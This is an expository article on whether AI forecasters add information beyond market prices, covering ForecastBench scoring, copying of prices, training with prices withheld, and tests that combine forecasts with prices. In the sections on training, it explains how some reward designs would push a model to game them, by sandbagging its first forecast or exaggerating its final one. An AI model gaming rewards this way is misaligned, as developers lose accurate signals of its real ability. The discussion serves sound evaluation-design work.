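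Seeing the market price improved GPT-4o's forecasts a great deal, but reading news articles made them worse, especially when it already had the price. Reading more can't worsen an ideal forecaster's average score. GPT-4o may have double-counted news that the price already reflected, like the model with the old court filing, or it may have misinterpreted the articles.

A year later, GPT-4.5 led all other models on ForecastBench's market questions, including several newer ones. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that it led because it stayed close to the market forecasts in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. It repeated the market forecast exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the market was half a percentage point.

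Copying had also hidden models' progress. The best Brier score on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when models saw the market's forecast, and by 0.036 a year when they had neither the forecast nor tools. A model that copies the market's forecast can improve only as much as that forecast does, so better and worse models get almost the same score.

GPT-4.5 was an extreme case. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) analysed 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench and found a correlation with the market price above 0.99 in nine of them and above 0.95 in 77. It also compared the benchmark's own models on identical questions with and without the price. It used the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. Over 2,916 matched pairs in 30 runs, seeing the price raised the score by a median of 15.66 points and helped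 in 29 of the runs.

The median scores were 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102. Without the price, the models forecast only slightly better than someone who always says 50%, so copying the price was close to the best they could do. Even with the price, they did worse than copying, because repeating it unchanged would have scored 70.93.

The price in the prompt was usually ten days old when the forecasts were due, which left some room to improve on it. Dominus found that the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date 0.0767. A model with a search tool could make up most of that difference by looking up the current price, or by reading ten days of news.

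A model can forecast close to the market price without copying it. *AIA Forecaster* describes a test on about 1,750 open markets, with the price hidden and the main market sites blocked. When the system could search the web, its average squared distance from the price fell from 0.091 to 0.052, because it was reading the same news as the traders.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, tried to separate the two explanations with 46 matched pairs from ForecastBench's first round. Seeing the price moved all 17 families of models towards it, by a median of 7.7 percentage points, and improved every family's Brier score. The researchers then measured how much adding the model's forecast to the price improved predictions of the outcomes. The gain in log score was close to zero in both cases, at 0.0008 when the model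 hadn't seen the price and 0.0028 when it had. The models had almost no useful information that the market lacked, so seeing the price did not make them discard any.

Models with good search tools can do more. *AIA Forecaster* reports what happened when its developers added search and the price separately, on ForecastBench questions taken from markets:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
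| Model with price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

When the model could see the market price but couldn't search, it did worse than the price. When it could also search, it did better than either source alone, so it must have done more than copy the price. These markets were easier to beat than the heavily traded ones on which the same system did worse than the price.

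Murphy obtained a less certain result with an agent that could search and see the price. On 200 market questions from late 2025, the price alone scored 81.5 on the Brier Index and the agent scored 2.3 points better, a difference that chance could explain. The agent keeps a running written summary of its evidence and its current probability. Without that summary, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.9, worse than the price it was given. The summary also reduced the typical spread between repeated forecasts on the same market question from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, so it may have helped partly by keeping forecasts closer to the price.

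All of these experiments used prompted, general-purpose models, and none rewarded the models for forecasting with a price in view. The GPT-4.5 result shows that a model may copy the price without such a reward. The experiments don't test whether a forecasting reward would strengthen that habit.

### Training with the price withheld

Afifi and colleagues trained a forecaster that could not copy the crowd's forecast. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. During training, they switched off their software's tools for looking up market prices, blocked prediction-market sites and known copies of them, and discarded pages dated after the cutoff. A second language model, Claude Haiku, checked every remaining search result for information from after the cutoff. The forecaster could therefore earn a reward only from research or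 what it already knew. Training took 33 updates, each on 64 questions.

They then gave the trained model and four leading commercial models the same 265 test questions, tools and limits, but no prices. They scored missing answers as 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 265 questions | Brier score, 104 questions priced at 30–70% | Cost of withholding the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 0.254 | 0.274 | about 0.04 |
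| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.055 to 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.055 to 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.316 | 0.055 to 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.319 | 0.055 to 0.075 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | none |
| Polymarket price | 0.189 | 0.232 | – |

The trained model scored better than all four, at about 5% of the running cost of Claude Opus 4.5. But its lead over Opus was only 0.002. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, chance alone would produce gaps of about 0.006 on this many questions. More importantly, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.250 and beaten every model in the test, even though the market's score shows that useful information was available.

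Overconfidence could explain why the trained model's Brier score was 0.004 worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. The model's forecasts differed from the actual frequency of events by an average of 12.8 percentage points. A gap that large adds at least 0.016 to the Brier score, four times the model's deficit. Some of the measured gap is due to chance, because each of the ten groups used to calculate it held only about 26 forecasts.

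Training did bring large improvements over the original model. The calibration error had been 18.5 points before training, and the share of questions answered rose from 79% to almost 100%. Attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and his co-authors attribute this to better discipline, since the trained model repeats fewer failed searches and reasons more from the information it has. The clearest gains were in giving an answer and in stating less extreme probabilities, both of which a model can learn without finding new evidence, although the paper's title describes learning to forecast by learning to search.

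The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which the models could look up the market price. Every model's Brier score fell to between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Access to the price lowered the scores by several times as much as any effect of training the researchers measured.

Seeing the price also changes the models' ranking. Subtracting the last column from the first gives about 0.21 for the trained model and 0.20 or less for Claude Opus 4.5, so the trained model, which does best without prices, falls behind Opus when both have them. The trained model, which is smaller, may have gained less because it did not always check the price. In one rollout on the question about a diplomatic meeting between Trump and Iran, it had the market tools but never called them. Its forecast of 20% scored 0.04, while copying the price of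 11 cents would have scored 0.01. Opus, without access to the price, forecast 35% and scored 0.12.

### Whether a reward has taught a model to copy

The model never saw a price in the main training run of Afifi and colleagues, so that run can't show a model learning to copy prices. Withholding the price worsened the trained and untrained models' forecasts by about the same amount, so training without prices left the price about as useful to the model as before.

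They also report that training a variant with the price visible reduced its calibration error from 9.9 to 6.5 percentage points. This improvement could come from learning to follow the price more closely, or only from learning to make less extreme forecasts. The original model's calibration improved by similar proportions with the price hidden, and even without search, which favours the second explanation. To test whether a model learns to copy prices, a developer could train two versions of it on the same questions, one with prices and one without, and then compare them on new questions without prices. If the version trained with prices had learned only to repeat them, it would do worse. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

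Some evidence comes from a pricing game in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), in which small language models repeatedly set prices against a rival seller. An untrained model charged a median of 8.60 and almost never chose 1.34. When the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to its prompt, it opened at exactly 1.34 in 51% of games. A model they had already trained with reinforcement learning followed the number even more closely, opening at 1.70 every time the line gave 1.70.

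When the prompt included the 1.34 line during training, a model started charging low prices from the first updates. Its rival was programmed to undercut only from a high price, so it soon stopped undercutting, and the model never practised a response. This was a single run in a game where copying a number is not forecasting, but it shows how a number in the prompt can keep a model out of the situations it would need to learn from. Similarly, a forecaster that copied the crowd from the start would have few rollouts in which research changed its answer.

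Even a reward that never mentions prices could encourage a model to look for them. The DeepForecaster models in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* learned from another model's grades of their research and could use Google search and a page reader. On 126 live Polymarket questions, the better of the two models scored 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the base model before training and 0.134 for the market. The grades reward probabilities with a defensible basis and penalise the use of leaked outcomes. A current market price is a very defensible basis and is not an outcome, so the grades could reward using it. When a model can search the open web, a score close to the market's can therefore come from better research or from finding the price. A developer who wants to know which has to block access to the price.

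### Keeping the price out of reach

People also copied the crowd when forecasting contests let them. Metaculus introduced its first tournament scoring system in April 2021 and found that a simple bot could do quite well by repeating the community's forecast on every question. In November it began hiding the community median at the start of questions. It later hid the median for longer on many Quarterly Cup questions to help identify exceptional forecasters.

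Hiding the crowd's median forecast prevents copying only while it is hidden. If a question is open for 100 days and the median is hidden for the first ten, a forecaster who joins on day 11 and copies it can still match the crowd for 90% of the time. Scoring only the forecast in place when the median appears, as Metaculus's spot scores usually do, prevents this, but forecasters can still copy Polymarket's price for the same event.

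In training, a developer can hide the market price from the model for the whole rollout, but blocking prediction-market sites may not be enough. News articles and bookmakers also publish odds, and a target company's share price reflects how likely investors think a takeover is. Bastani and colleagues expect that capable agents may start looking up markets without being told to.

A model can also learn something about the price from how the questions were chosen. If a developer keeps only questions priced between 10% and 90%, as Afifi and colleagues did, the model can learn from the outcomes that very confident forecasts rarely score well. This holds for the test questions, which the developer selected the same way, but not for users' questions, many of which have an obvious answer.

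Contests between AI agents need a further precaution, because agents can copy each other. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest, each agent commits to its forecasts by submitting a coded version that the others can't read, then publishes the forecasts after the deadline. An agent can still copy the market price, which is public throughout, for a safe score of zero.

A developer can also have the model research the question and commit to a private forecast before it sees the price and gives a final forecast. A proper score on the first forecast rewards research, because the model can't copy a price it hasn't seen. A proper score on the final forecast rewards combining the research and the price well. The developer should apply the first reward only to the text written before the price appears. Otherwise, a rollout with poor research could still gain from a good final forecast.

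Rewarding the improvement from the first forecast to the second would teach the model to make its first forecast as bad as possible. Suppose the true chance and the price are both 60%, and the model's private estimate is 55%. If it reports 55% and then copies the price, its expected Brier score improves by only 0.0025, but if it first reports 0%, the score improves by 0.36. Rewarding only the final forecast would give the model no reason to put any effort into the first.

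### Adding the price afterwards

One objection to withholding prices is that users want the best forecast they can get. Someone deciding whether to insure a shipment, for example, doesn't benefit when a forecaster ignores good evidence to demonstrate independence. On the questions of Afifi and colleagues, a model's Brier score was 0.04 to 0.075 worse without the price.

But a developer can withhold the price in training and still use it in the final answer. In *AIA Forecaster*, a weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price beat both on heavily traded markets, scoring 0.106 against 0.111 for the price alone. A model that had learned to copy the price would have added nothing to this average, however good its own score. Users can already see the price, so on these questions the model is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the price and is right.

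*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found something similar in markets on whether company executives will use a particular word when they present their results. The researchers put the market price in the model's prompt as a baseline to evaluate against the text evidence. The model's probabilities became better calibrated, particularly where the price was neither high nor low, and combining them with the price improved the predictions again. The study covers one narrow kind of market, in which the relevant evidence is text that a language model can read well.

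A fixed average of the model's forecast and the market price doesn't adjust when the model's information is newer than the price. Suppose the price is 60 cents and a court issued a ruling five minutes ago that raises the true chance to 90%. A model that has read the ruling forecasts 90%, but an average with one third of its weight on the model is only 70%. A model shown the price and the time it last changed could stay at 90%. This is a reason to train the model to make a private forecast and then reconsider it with the price visible, rather than rely on a formula.

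The other reply is that many questions have no market price. Stewart wrote in *Ben Stewart's quick takes* that it would be a massive disappointment if access to crowd forecasts explained much of the models' performance, since the promise of AI forecasting was good answers to any question one might think of. For example, a company won't find a market on whether its supplier will miss a deadline. The relevant test for such questions is one without prices, and in Afifi and colleagues' test of this kind, the best model did no better than always forecasting 50%. But that test used questions on which traders were themselves unsure and allowed each model only three searches, so the same models may do better on the supplier question, especially if the company gives them its records.

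## Measuring what a forecaster adds to the crowd

Neither a forecaster's Brier score nor the difference between its score and the market's shows whether it adds information to the market price. A model that copies the price can match the market's accuracy without adding anything, and a less accurate model's forecasts may reflect information that traders have missed. A direct test is to combine the forecast with the price and check whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone.

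### The copier's score on ForecastBench

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On these questions, the main leaderboard still averages the difference described earlier, the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, using the price on the day the forecasts were due. It adds a constant C, the market's own average squared error over the whole pool of market questions. Since March 2026 it has converted the result to the Brier Index:

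100 × (1 − √(C + average difference)).

Dominus used the published code to calculate what a forecaster would score by copying the market price. On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. A forecaster that submitted the due-date price would have an average difference of zero and score 72.26. One that copied the older price in the prompt, whose squared error is 0.0076 higher, would get the score of 70.93 mentioned earlier.

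| Forecaster | Average difference from the due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, an AI system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Price shown to forecasters | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than someone who copied the price they were shown.

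Dominus also tested whether luck could explain the differences, using 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) looked better than the market. Chance alone would produce about two such results if the roughly 90 forecasters who were not clearly worse than the market were all exactly as good as the market.

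The test subtracts a later, more accurate price than the one the 442 were shown. A forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would average 0.0076 worse than zero, so some of the 442 may have matched or slightly beaten the price they saw, although Dominus describes them as losing to it.

Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included from the start as its human comparison. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

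### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. It reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also said Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

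The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's overall score and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and DeepMind systems. Small samples can also produce high p-values, so these results do not prove equality. The superforecasters' market score comes from only 57 resolved questions, and its 95% interval extends about 0.017 either side of the average, while Cassi's lead over them is 0.0047. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than outperformance, and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024.

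Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters were not working as they normally do. It says that in July 2024 they forecast largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments found that teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute concedes its main point about the old baseline.

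Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices, though it hasn't shown that they do. GPT-4.5 had done so, as noted earlier, and Good Judgment writes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that it would be surprising if other entrants hadn't started looking up live prices. Copying the due-date price would score 72.3, well below Cassi's 76.6, so it can't explain Cassi's lead over that price.

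A forecaster that beats a crowd may have copied a better price from another market. ForecastBench takes some questions from platforms such as Manifold, where people don't bet real money. If Polymarket has a busier market on the same event, a system could beat Manifold's forecast by copying Polymarket's. Subtracting one crowd's error from a forecaster's doesn't show whether the forecaster relied on another crowd.

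The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. If seeing the price makes an AI's score suspect, it makes people's scores suspect too, although the superforecasters did improve on the price.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market and, according to its explanation of one forecast, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. This improved their Brier score relative to the market's by less than 0.01. It would take many such decisions to establish an advantage, and a single miss at 100% would worsen the score by far more than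 0.01.

The Brier Index has also caused confusion. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but harder questions had entered the pool and raised C by 37%. In April, Good Judgment converted the index back into Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's value of C, the same gap of 0.020 would make the AI's error only a third larger. The average difference from the market is a better number to quote because it doesn't depend on C.

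The Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander thinks the next problem is learning how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

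### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered thousands of others since. ForecastBench's organisers used a simulation to choose a score for such cases. They gave simulated forecasters a known level of skill and measured how closely each score's ranking matched the true one. Dominus reports the rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match:

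| Score | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Brier score adjusted for difficulty | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score, "absolute" version | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The plain Brier score does worst because it rewards forecasters for being given easy questions. The Peer score adjusts for difficulty, but it depends on who else answered. Suppose Clara answers a question alongside experts, and her Brier score is 0.02 worse than theirs. Ben answers another question alongside novices and does 0.02 better than they do. Ben looks better if each is compared only with their peers. But suppose the experts beat the novices by 0.06 on other questions that both groups answered. Ben is then 0.04 worse than the experts, which puts him 0.02 behind Clara.

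Difficulty adjustment makes this correction by estimating every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together. It needs enough overlap in the questions forecasters answer to compare them. If the experts and novices had never answered the same question, nobody could tell whether Clara's question was hard or her rivals were good.

On market questions, the main leaderboard uses the market's squared error in place of an estimate of difficulty. This is fair to forecasters who answer different questions only if their advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. But Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. The gap between these two groups of questions is 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 strongest forecasters, the gap is 0.013.

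One likely reason is that a price of 97 cents can be at most three points too low, while a price of 50 cents can be far off in either direction. A forecaster who happened to get mostly toss-ups would therefore look better than one who got mostly near-certain questions. In this case, the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006, making them look slightly worse.

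### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the adjustment by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. For its bot tournaments, it recruits ten professional forecasters and hides their forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten bots with the highest total scores on tournament questions outside the comparison, so that a bot can't qualify by being lucky on the comparison questions. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

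The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score, which is 100 times the log difference from the professionals' forecast. The results for 2024, 2025 and spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and those for summer 2026 come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
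| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0, from p = 0.935 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did, compared with 99.7% as much in summer 2026. Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer, so almost all the evidence of improvement comes from the difference between mid-2025 and early 2026. The professionals won the spring contest by only 1.25 points, so Good Judgment was out of date when it said in July 2026 that they had won every contest by a large margin.

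The bots' scores fell before they rose, but the fall doesn't mean that the bots were getting worse. The first two contests had only yes/no questions. Later ones also had numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which the bots scored lower (−23.2 and −32.9 in the second quarter of 2025, compared with −14.8 on yes/no questions). The professionals were also getting better at working as a team. A simple bot that used GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96, which suggests that the other bots had improved.

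The change in question mix explains little of the bots' later recovery. If the bots had scored the same on each question type as they did in mid-2025, the spring 2026 mix would have raised their overall score only from −20.03 to −18.7.

These contests address some of Good Judgment's complaints about ForecastBench, because the human forecasts are recent and the professionals can see and discuss one another's reasoning. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, so the bots may have had slightly newer information. A bot can still find a market price for the same event even when the professionals' forecasts are hidden.

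A bot team's score depends heavily on which bots are in it. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the score of the ten selected bots. Even the best bots did less well on their own, since professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked bots and professionals together.

A score near zero here can't come from copying the professionals, but it still doesn't show whether the two teams would do better together.

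### How the comparison changes as a market matures

*TimeSeek*, which found AI systems most competitive soon after a market opens, tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search the web but couldn't see the prices. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had these skill scores against the price on the same day:

| Point in the market's life | Skill score |
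|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 |
| One quarter | +0.059 |
| Half | −0.136 |
| Three quarters | −0.165 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 |

An early price may reflect only a few trades, and half of these markets traded less than about $35,000 in total. A forecast that beats such a price is useful to anyone who needs one that day, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster would beat a large, informed crowd.

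The last figure is also erratic because the skill score divides by the market's error, which is very small near closing. Suppose all 150 markets are priced at 98 cents, the true chance of each event is 98%, and a model forecasts 90% for each. On average, three of the events will not happen, but the actual number will vary.

| Upsets among 150 markets | Market's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Brier difference | Skill score |
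|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0068 | 0.0153 | −0.0085 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 0.0196 | 0.0260 | −0.0064 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 0.0388 | 0.0420 | −0.0032 | −0.08 |

The model is equally good in every row. The difference changes by about 0.005, while the skill score goes from far below zero to near zero. With no upsets at all, about one time in twenty, the skill score is −24. *TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals, so its exact figures near closing deserve little weight.

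*Forecast-Dojo* shows that models fall further behind as markets mature, even without the division. Ye and colleagues compared forecasts from the first and last thirds of each event's life. With search but no notes from earlier dates, the models found more evidence as time passed, and their average Brier score improved from 0.670 to 0.606. The market's score improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438, so the gap grew from 0.073 to 0.168.

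The models in this test never saw a price, so the log difference from the market measures their own research and judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a notebook carried between dates, had the best score at −0.104, which means it gave the actual outcome about 90% of the probability the market did. Without any tools, the same model scored −0.422, or 66%, so search closed most of the gap with the market.

The market's lead over the models is probably even larger than measured. Ye and colleagues removed events whose actual outcome the market had already priced as almost certain. This put the market at a disadvantage, because very confident prices were more likely to stay in the test if they were wrong, but it still beat the models.

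A model can add information to the market price even if its forecasts are less accurate on average. In *TimeSeek*, Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 points on 81 occasions when the price was above 90 or below 10 cents. At those prices, a disagreement that large means Claude gave the less likely outcome a higher probability than the market did. That outcome happened 16 times, so Claude's forecast was worse than the price in four cases out of five. But the prices implied that it should have happened at most eight times. Claude overestimated the probability of these outcomes, yet its disagreement seems to have identified events that the market underrated. The evidence is thin, because the test used each market up to five times, so the 16 cases could come from as few as four markets.

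### Does adding the forecast improve the price?

The combination test gives a forecaster credit for such information even if the forecasts are less accurate than the price. In the simplest version, the tester takes a weighted average of the forecast and the price, and looks for the weights that give the lowest Brier score. If the best weight on the forecast is zero, the forecast adds nothing. Mantic used the same idea to look for the best combination of forecasts from several models.

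Suppose half of all events in some category happen. Traders follow a poll that points to the right outcome 80% of the time, so the price is always 80 or 20 cents. A model can't see the poll, but it reads local news that points to the right outcome two thirds of the time, and it reports 67% or 33%. The poll and the news err independently, so they agree on 60% of the questions. When they agree, the odds that the market favours the right outcome are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. When they disagree, the odds are 4/2 = 2 to 1, or 67%.

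The middle columns give the probability each forecast assigns to the outcome the market favours.

| Forecast | News agrees with poll | News disagrees | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Model that copies the price | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Model that reads the news | 67% | 33% | 0.222 |
| Weighted average, 18% on the news model | 78% | 72% | 0.157 |
| Combined odds of price and news model | 89% | 67% | 0.148 |

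The copier easily beats the news model on both Brier score and difference from the market. In the combination test, however, the copier adds nothing, while adding the news model's forecast improves on the market price. Even the best possible weighted average gains only about a quarter as much as combining the odds. When the two sources agree, each makes the other more convincing, so the best forecast is more extreme than either, which an average can never be.

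Independence matters more here than accuracy. If both forecasts' errors average out to zero, the best weighted average uses some of the model's forecast whenever

correlation of the two errors < typical size of the price's error / typical size of the model's error.

If the price typically differs from the true chance by 10 points and the model by 15, the model helps as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.67. A model that copies the price and adds a little random noise is exactly at its own limit, so it gets no weight, however small the noise.

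On heavily traded markets, the combination beat the price, but the system alone scored 0.126, worse than the price. *AIA Forecaster* reports a weight of about a third for the system, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%. To calculate the combined score, the developers left out each forecast in turn when fitting the weight. But each of the 322 markets had forecasts from five dates, so the other four forecasts of the same event were still used to fit the weight. If the interval treats those forecasts as independent, it is too narrow.

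On 76 ForecastBench market questions, by contrast, the system got 87% of the weight, and including the price slightly worsened its Brier score, from 0.075 to 0.079. The interval for the weight was 42% to 100%, so the price may still have contained information the system lacked.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* used a version of the test that combines odds, and measured the gain in log score over the price on 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. In the example above, the news would add 0.036. The benchmark's own models added an average of 0.0012, with no increase between 2024 and 2026. Individual superforecasters added 0.091 in the single round for which their forecasts are public. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 and the models −0.003, but the interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.177.

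These figures depend on a correction for small samples. A fitted formula matches past outcomes at least as well after any forecast is added to it, even a random one. With N questions, this illusory gain averages 1/(2N), which is 0.002 for a model with 250 questions and 0.018 for a superforecaster with 28. The models' corrected contribution is less than 0.002.

The two studies are compatible if new information comes from research. ForecastBench runs its own models without the search tools that systems like *AIA Forecaster* use. Outside teams' systems, many of which had such tools, added 0.0040 on average, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the best round.

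The test is also too noisy to rank individual models. When the researchers split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. Brier rankings are reliable, but they can reward models for copying the market price. In the July 2024 round, the price scored better than all 130 versions of the models. Of the top 15 versions, 14 had the price in their prompts, and the top-ranked version added no measurable information to it.

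A forecast can pass the combination test without containing new information about the event. Suppose a market's prices are too close to 50 cents, so events priced at 75 cents happen 89% of the time. A forecaster who says 95% whenever the price is 75 cents would get 70% of the weight in an average with the price, even though a fixed rule could produce the same forecasts from the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* may have benefited from this, because its last step pushes every forecast away from 50%. A tester can prevent this by correcting the price for its usual bias before adding the forecast. The version of the test that combines odds does this automatically, because it first fits a correction to the price.

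If the test uses an old price, a system on ForecastBench could pass by copying the current one, so here too the test's price has to be as recent as the forecaster's information.

Rewarding a model for the improvement in the combined forecast encourages it to exaggerate if the developer fixes its weight in advance. Suppose the model has one third of the weight, the market price is 60 cents, and the model's actual estimate is 70%. The model should then report 90%, because that brings the weighted average to 70%. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the model's own forecast with a proper score and fitting the weight only after training.
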